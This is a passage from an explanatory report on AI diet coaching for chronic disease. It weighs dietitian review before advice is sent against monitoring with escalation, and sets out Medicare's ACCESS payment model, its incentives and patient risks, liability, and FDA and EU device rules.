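False alarms matter as much as missed dangers. The AI judges in the conflict study flagged one of the 16 plans that the dietitian considered free of critical errors. In a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 30%. Applied to the 470 safe plans here, that rate would produce 141 false alarms and 23.5 hours of extra review. With the four hours for the 24 dangerous plans, review would take 27.5 hours, longer than reading every plan for three minutes.

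The dietitian could use some of the time saved by a good filter to check for dangerous plans it missed. Reviewing a random tenth of the 460 unflagged plans would add 7 hours 40 minutes. Those 46 plans would include a dangerous one only about every other week, so the sample would protect few patients directly. But over several months it would show whether the filter was missing six or 20 dangerous plans a week.

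### The case for approving plans first

The Turkish Dietetic Association favours prior review. According to Göz and colleagues, its 2026 position paper defines AI output in medical nutrition therapy as a draft and leaves the final judgement to the dietitian. It calls for mandatory oversight in high-risk groups, including people with diabetes or chronic kidney disease.

CHCPBC, the regulator of dietitians in British Columbia, also expects dietitians to judge the quality and validity of what AI models produce, and to improve their analysis and questioning skills for that purpose. In *RD Dietetic Artificial Intelligence QA 2024*, it accepts that AI can save time on tasks such as record keeping and updating educational resources. This guidance dates from August 2024, before the current models. *Digital Nutrition Care Ecosystem*, a November 2026 academic proposal for dietitian-led care, likewise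 describes AI-generated output as provisional and in need of professional review.

Some diets can injure a patient on the first day. If a woman taking a sulfonylurea starts a low-carbohydrate plan at dinner, she may already be confused from low blood sugar when an alert arrives. A dietitian who reads the plan that morning can contact her doctor before she eats. Dietitians' associations have an interest in keeping dietitians involved, but this reason for reviewing plans in advance does not depend on that interest.

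A reviewer can also find out information that is missing from the record. When a plan for rapid weight loss looks reasonable on paper, a dietitian may remember that the patient once had an eating disorder, or call to ask. In the example above, a dietitian who caught only one in three dangerous plans would still stop 10 a week. The risk is that the service, the patient and the developers treat the other 20 as safe because a professional approved them.

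### The case for monitoring with escalation

Having a clinician approve every message before it is sent becomes impractical when an AI coach messages patients every day. If each of 500 patients received one message a day, a clinician would have to approve 3,500 messages a week. At one minute each, that would take more than 58 hours, and patients would have to wait for answers to simple questions, such as what to eat for lunch.

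Monitoring also detects harm that no reviewer could find in the plan. A patient may eat only half the planned food, catch a stomach infection or forget that a doctor has changed a dose. Sensors and regular questions to the patient can pick up low glucose, falling blood pressure or rapid weight loss whether or not the advice was sound. A glucose alert also doesn't depend on how convincing the plan was.

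The Cleveland Clinic trial combined the two approaches by leaving food advice to the app and drug changes to clinicians. Clinicians therefore spent their time on the decisions where a mistake could do the most immediate harm, but the trial did not compare this arrangement with one in which clinicians approved every meal recommendation.

Monitoring is weakest for problems that may not trigger an alert, such as high potassium, ketoacidosis in someone taking an SGLT2 inhibitor, or an eating disorder. A service that relies on alerts for patients at risk of these problems needs blood tests and direct questions as well as sensors.

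Xu and colleagues propose choosing between the arrangements based on how severe the harm could be, how often the patient is exposed to the advice, how independently the software acts, whether the harm is easy to detect and reverse, and whether a professional can stop the advice before release. Under their scheme, a recipe idea for a healthy adult needs little supervision. Disease-specific advice whose harm is usually reversible requires review before release and a record that others can audit. The highest tier, which requires the strongest evidence, covers unsupervised disease management, advice that affects medication and advice for people with advanced organ disease.

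For many people with diabetes or high blood pressure, a clinician could approve the first plan and any new plan that follows a change in drugs, diagnoses or important blood results. Between those points, the AI coach could suggest meals and walks within the limits the clinician had approved, and alert someone when a warning sign appeared. A request to fast, cut out a food group or lose weight quickly would go back to the clinician.

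Any arrangement in which a clinician reviews AI-written advice needs its own test. Xu and colleagues suggest comparing the model alone, the professional alone and the two together, and recording both the errors reviewers stop and the good advice they wrongly overrule. A clinic could run a simpler check by adding a few dangerous plans for invented patients to the dietitian's weekly queue. If the dietitian approved most of them, the clinic would learn, before a real patient came to harm, that its review was failing.

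## Medicare's payment scheme for technology-supported chronic care

On 5 July 2026, Medicare began paying organisations to manage chronic diseases with apps, connected devices and remote clinicians. The ten-year programme is called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). An organisation earns its full fee only if at least half of its patients reach targets such as lower blood pressure. It must name a physician director who answers for its care, but no clinician has to approve what an AI coach tells a patient. Each organisation decides how much prior review or monitoring to add.

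### Conditions and payments

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, limits ACCESS to people in Original Medicare, the version that the government runs itself. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the most an organisation can receive for each patient:

| Track | Who qualifies | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with high blood pressure, or with at least two of prediabetes, abnormal cholesterol and obesity (or overweight with a large waist) | $360 | $180 |
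| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with diabetes, stage 3 kidney disease or disease from narrowed arteries | $420 | $210 |
| Musculoskeletal | People with pain lasting more than three months | $180 | None |
| Behavioural health | People with depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

The woman in the first section, who has type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure, would belong in the second track.

For a patient with high blood pressure, Medicare pays 80% of the $360. The patient owes the rest, unless the organisation waives that share for everyone. CMS pays half of Medicare's share in monthly instalments and withholds the other half until the results are in:

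$360 × 0.80 = $288 from Medicare

$288 ÷ 12 = $24 a month, for six months

$288 − (6 × $24) = $144 withheld

The withheld money depends on the whole organisation's results. If at least 50% of its patients meet all their targets, it can receive everything. Below that, payment falls in proportion, according to CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. A 40% success rate earns 40 ÷ 50, or 80% of the full amount. The reduction stops at half. For an organisation with 1,000 first-year patients with high blood pressure, Medicare's share would be:

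| Patients who meet every target | Medicare pays |
|---|---|
| 500 or more | $288,000 |
| 400 | $230,400 |
| 250 or fewer | $144,000 |

Each additional success is worth $576 between 250 and 500 successes, and nothing outside that range. Organisations have other reasons to improve, since CMS plans to publish their results and can expel poor performers. CMS also plans to raise the 50% threshold the longer an organisation stays in the programme, but it will stay at 50% for everyone until the end of 2027.

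### One patient's year in the programme

CMS was mailing letters about ACCESS to Medicare patients in November 2026, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a notice from the pharmacists' association NCPA. A patient with high blood pressure, for example, can sign up with a coaching company without a referral, which AAFP's *CMS announces tech-driven alternative payment model* calls unusual.

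The company must first tell the applicant that ACCESS is a test and that CMS may randomly assign him to a comparison group. In the first year, about one applicant in ten goes into that group and cannot join the track for 12 months. If he gets a place, he consents orally or in writing and can leave or switch companies after 90 days.

The company has 60 days to submit his starting measurements. It sends him a blood-pressure cuff that transmits its own readings, because CMS does not accept numbers typed in by hand. Each submission must average at least three readings. His are 154, 150 and 152 mmHg, an average of 152. He weighs 95 kg and is 175 cm tall, which gives a body mass index of 31.0. He has neither prediabetes nor abnormal cholesterol, so the company has to report a starting HbA1c and cholesterol result but does not have to improve them. By the end of the year, he needs to reach:

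- a systolic pressure below 130 mmHg, or at least 15 mmHg lower than at the start (137 or less);
- a body mass index below 30 (under 91.9 kg), or a weight loss of at least 5% (90.25 kg or less).

Older CMS documents and some news reports give the required fall in blood pressure as 10 mmHg, but the current figure is 15.

CMS lets the company choose its method. An AI coach might read the patient's blood pressure readings and food diary, suggest dinners with less salt and set a walking target. After three months, when the company has to report again, his blood pressure is still 146 mmHg, so one of its doctors prescribes a second tablet. At the end of the year he averages 135 mmHg and weighs 91.5 kg, a body mass index of 29.9. He counts as a success because he has met both targets. At 93 kg he would have counted as a failure despite the same fall in blood pressure, because CMS gives no credit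 for meeting only some of the targets.

His result raises the company's success rate, which determines how much of the withheld money CMS releases. The result alone does not trigger a payment.

The company must also ask who his usual doctor is and, if he agrees, try to send that doctor electronic updates. These are due within 10 days of starting care, within 30 days of finishing it, and within 10 days of any transfer to a clinician who can provide care the company cannot. The doctor can charge Medicare about $30 for reviewing an update and recording what they did about it, up to about $100 a year.

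CMS encourages updates about other important changes but does not require them, so the man's doctor may not hear about the second tablet for months. Ten days is also too long to wait when someone taking a sulfonylurea starts a low-carbohydrate diet. The company's clinicians would have to adjust the drug, or phone the patient's doctor, before the diet began.

### What the payment encourages

CMS pays the company the same whether medication or diet lowered a patient's blood pressure. Medicare also pays for drugs and laboratory tests separately, so they do not come out of the company's fee. Prescribing may therefore be the cheapest way to reach a target. That could help patients who need more medication, but it means a high success rate in ACCESS will not show that AI coaching works.

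With coaching alone, many organisations would probably fall short of the 50% threshold. In the Johns Hopkins trial, only 17% of the app group lost at least 5% of their weight in a year. In the trial by Persell and colleagues, a coaching app lowered systolic pressure by 2 mmHg more than tracking did. An organisation whose patients mostly have obesity would need half of them to reach both the weight and blood-pressure targets, which seems very unlikely without drugs.

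It could also look for patients who are already close to the targets. Someone who starts at 131 mmHg only has to drop by 2, and someone with a body mass index under 30 only has to avoid gaining more than 5% of their weight. CMS argues that measuring improvement from each patient's starting point makes organisations less likely to avoid people far from the targets. This approach does help a patient who starts at 170 mmHg, but those closest to the targets are still the easiest successes, and organisations can advertise directly to patients.

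Organisations also have some choice over when to take the last measurement. They can submit final results from 90 days before the end of the year until 60 days after it, and a later relapse does not cancel a success. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so a company that sees every reading could wait for a good week. After an early success, CMS still collects readings for monitoring, and it may ask for device logs if a pattern looks suspicious.

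Another rule could discourage referrals to dietitians. CMS cuts an organisation's payment if more than 10% of its patients start certain similar services elsewhere for the same condition. These services include a first visit for medical nutrition therapy, training in diabetes self-management and Medicare's diabetes prevention programme. If 20% of patients start one of them, the organisation loses about 11% of its payment (1 − 80 ÷ 90). CMS wants to avoid paying twice for the same care, but the rule gives a company a reason not to send a kidney patient to an outside dietitian, even when its AI coach cannot meet the needs of that patient.

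The company could employ its own dietitian, but the fee buys little of that person's time. In the *Med-Diet* experiment, nutritionists took an average of 12.8 minutes to revise each AI-written plan. At that pace, reviewing a new plan every week would take:

52 × 12.8 minutes = 666 minutes, or 11.1 hours a year

$360 ÷ 11.1 hours = about $32 an hour

That $32 would also have to cover the cuff, the software and the doctor. Reviewing the first plan and four later revisions would take only about an hour a year. The rates therefore favour monitoring with escalation and reserving prior review for the first plan and the riskiest changes.

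### Falls, hypoglycaemia and disordered eating

A patient can meet every target and still come to harm. If the man's blood pressure drops to 112 mmHg because he has lost weight while taking two tablets, he may faint when he stands up, yet the reading counts as a success. CMS excludes people at high risk of falling from the musculoskeletal track but not from the blood-pressure track. The closest rule in the blood-pressure track excludes frail people aged 81 and over.

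A patient who breaks a hip and leaves the programme counts as a failure, which gives the company some reason to prevent falls. But a patient who enters long-term nursing-home care becomes ineligible, and CMS removes ineligible patients from the calculation. A fall that puts a patient in long-term care could therefore have no effect on the company's success rate.

For people with diabetes, the HbA1c target is a final result below 7.5% or a fall of one percentage point. Frequent hypoglycaemia can help a patient meet it. A woman whose HbA1c falls from 8.6% to 7.4% partly because she has hypoglycaemia every night would meet the target, and the hypoglycaemia would not cause her to miss any other target.

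CMS excludes people with active eating disorders, but its rules do not name a screening test to find undiagnosed cases. The rules also set no upper limit on weight loss, so a woman who loses 15% of her weight by skipping meals meets the target as fully as one who loses 5% by eating well.

Other parts of the programme could detect some of this harm. Each organisation needs a written plan for reporting and handling safety problems, and CMS monitors insurance claims and clinical data for signs of overtreatment. The official evaluation will also use claims, which record hospital stays after a fall or severe hypoglycaemia, and it will have the randomised comparison group that the Johns Hopkins trial lacked. CMS could also refuse to count a patient as a success if the claims show an emergency visit for hypoglycaemia.

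### The medical director's duties and legal responsibility

CMS calls the physician in charge the medical director in some documents and the clinical director in others. The director helps write and approve the organisation's clinical policies, makes sure staff follow them, monitors results, checks that the reported data are reasonable and guides corrections. The director can be an employee or a contractor. CMS sets no minimum hours and no limit on how many patients one director can cover.

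The rules contain little that is specific to AI. They give a virtual exercise programme guided by AI and overseen by a physiotherapist as an example of suitable care. They also allow software to treat patients directly under a clinician's oversight, and do not distinguish language models from other programs. Applicants describe their technology in no more than 1,000 characters. Organisations must later tell CMS about changes in ownership or licensing, but software changes are not on the list of changes to report. An upgrade like the one that let the Tessa chatbot write its own answers could therefore go unreported, unless device rules applied.

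The director answers to CMS, which can demand corrections or end the organisation's participation. State malpractice and product-liability law mainly determines whether an injured patient could win compensation. Suppose an AI coach recommends a potassium-based salt substitute to a woman with kidney disease who takes losartan, and she develops a dangerous heart rhythm. Her lawyer might blame the director for inadequate safety procedures, the company for running the coach without her medication list, or the developer for a defective product. A director who never saw the message could still face questions about whether anyone had tested the coach on patients like her.

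Bettelheim (2026) notes in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that paying for more automation could raise difficult questions about who is liable for mistakes. Under ACCESS, the answer is clear only for patients who need more care than the organisation offers. The organisation must refer them in good faith to a suitable clinician, who then becomes responsible for their treatment.

### Where wellness advice becomes a medical device

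An AI coach may also need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* explains that software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Software that deals only with general wellness usually is not. Organisations in ACCESS are responsible for making sure that any device they use is legally marketed for that purpose.

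The FDA revised its general wellness guidance in January 2026. The guidance covers low-risk products that encourage healthy living. Their makers can mention a disease in a limited way, for example by claiming that physical activity, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. The revision also lets some wearables estimate figures such as blood pressure for wellness purposes, as long as they do not diagnose a disease or prompt medical treatment. These invented messages show roughly where the line falls:

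| Subject | Probably general wellness | Probably a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | "A walk after lunch is a good way to stay active." | "Your pressure is 158. Walk for 30 minutes twice a day to treat your hypertension." |
| Salt | "Try lemon instead of salt tonight." | "Your pressure is still high on losartan, so cut your sodium to 1,500 mg a day." |
| Carbohydrate | "Porridge with berries makes a filling breakfast." | "This meal has 45 g of carbohydrate. Take 4.5 units of insulin." |

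The FDA considers what the maker intends the whole product to do, so one message rarely determines whether software counts as a medical device. The FDA chooses not to enforce device rules for some software that helps people manage a diagnosed condition without suggesting a specific treatment, such as a program that reminds them to record their blood pressure. Software that makes recommendations to a clinician may fall outside the device rules if the clinician can check the basis for them. Sending a meal plan to a dietitian first could therefore change the software's legal status as well as the plan's safety.

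Whether a product is regulated depends more on its purpose than on who uses it. A tip to try a potassium-based salt substitute could pass as wellness advice, even though it could seriously injure the woman who takes losartan. Much of Tessa's advice about calorie deficits would also have passed as wellness advice. Advice on insulin doses is regulated, but much of the dangerous diet advice described in earlier sections is not.

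An FDA pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) lets some device makers into ACCESS before they have the authorisation their device would normally need. They can ask the FDA not to enforce that requirement while organisations in ACCESS use the device. In return, they collect data on how it performs and follow any risk-reduction plan they have discussed with the FDA. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas, according to JD Supra's *Application Window Opens Soon for CMS ACCESS Model*. Patients must give extra consent after learning that the device is in a pilot and that the FDA will receive some of their data. A device's place in TEMPO does not mean the FDA has found it safe and effective, since the pilot exists partly to gather that evidence.

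Under EU law, whether software is a medical device also depends on the maker's intended purpose, and lifestyle and well-being software does not count as one. But the EU is often stricter than the US about software with a medical purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally belongs to class IIa or higher, so before selling it the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess devices. The EU also has no general counterpart to the FDA's practice of not enforcing its rules for low-risk software. An AI coach that helps people manage diagnosed high blood pressure could therefore need independent certification in Germany but reach American patients without any FDA review.

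### Who joined and who stayed out

PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care, reports that CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations into the ACCESS Model by April 2026, and that most had not served Medicare patients before. Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* names some of them, including the AI doctor start-up Doctronic, the nutrition therapy company Berry Street, and Withings and Whoop, which make connected devices and wearables.

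Several of the largest digital health companies did not join the scheme. Omada Health's president, Wei-Li Shao, supports paying for results but told Fierce Healthcare that the rates do not cover the cost of good care. Hinge Health did not apply either, and Sword Health was not taking part. Brandon Ballinger, co-founder of the heart-health start-up Empirical Health, replied that companies should "just stop whining about the reimbursement rates" and deliver care more efficiently. He thinks Medicare set the rates so that organisations have to use clinician-supervised software as well as staff.

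John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, welcomed ACCESS in the AMA's *New voluntary CMS pay model encourages use of health tech* as a way to overcome outdated payment barriers. Sutton and Shiff (2025), both CMS officials, argue in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* that paying for each activity can limit innovation and increase costs, and that many people in Original Medicare have had little access to digital tools. Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer, told Fierce Healthcare that AI agents could contact almost every patient with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whereas human teams had to concentrate on those at highest risk.

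Ashul Govil, medical director at Story Health, a digital specialty-care company, agrees that ACCESS can succeed only with heavy use of AI, but doubts that the companies are ready. He says most of the accepted companies have never really delivered care or shown results for patients, and that responsible companies should accept early losses while they learn what is safe. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, similarly argues that CMS is adding financial risk through four programmes, including ACCESS, faster than many providers can build the data systems they need. Patrick Sheehan of Withings worries that selling directly to patients could fragment their care if companies do not work closely with primary care doctors.

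Both sides want clinicians to oversee the AI, but they disagree about whether $360 a year pays for enough oversight. That depends partly on how often the AI coach makes serious errors and how many of those errors an alert would catch, and organisations do not have to publish either figure.

Bettelheim describes a plan for AI in health care that CMS published in November 2026. The plan proposes paying for results in AI-enabled lifestyle coaching and chronic disease management, starting with lower-risk uses and allowing more autonomy if the evidence supports it. It also calls for a "better than today" standard of safety and effectiveness. That standard is reasonable for patients who now get no coaching, but it doesn't specify what to compare the AI with. An AI coach could be better than nothing for most people with high blood pressure and still be worse than a dietitian for someone who also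 has kidney disease.

In September 2026, CMS announced new ACCESS tracks for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), substance use disorders and quitting tobacco (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). These will open in spring 2027, and the administration also wants to extend ACCESS to primary care. The first patients will not complete a full year until July 2027, so CMS chose the new conditions before it could know how many patients had met their targets or how many had been harmed.
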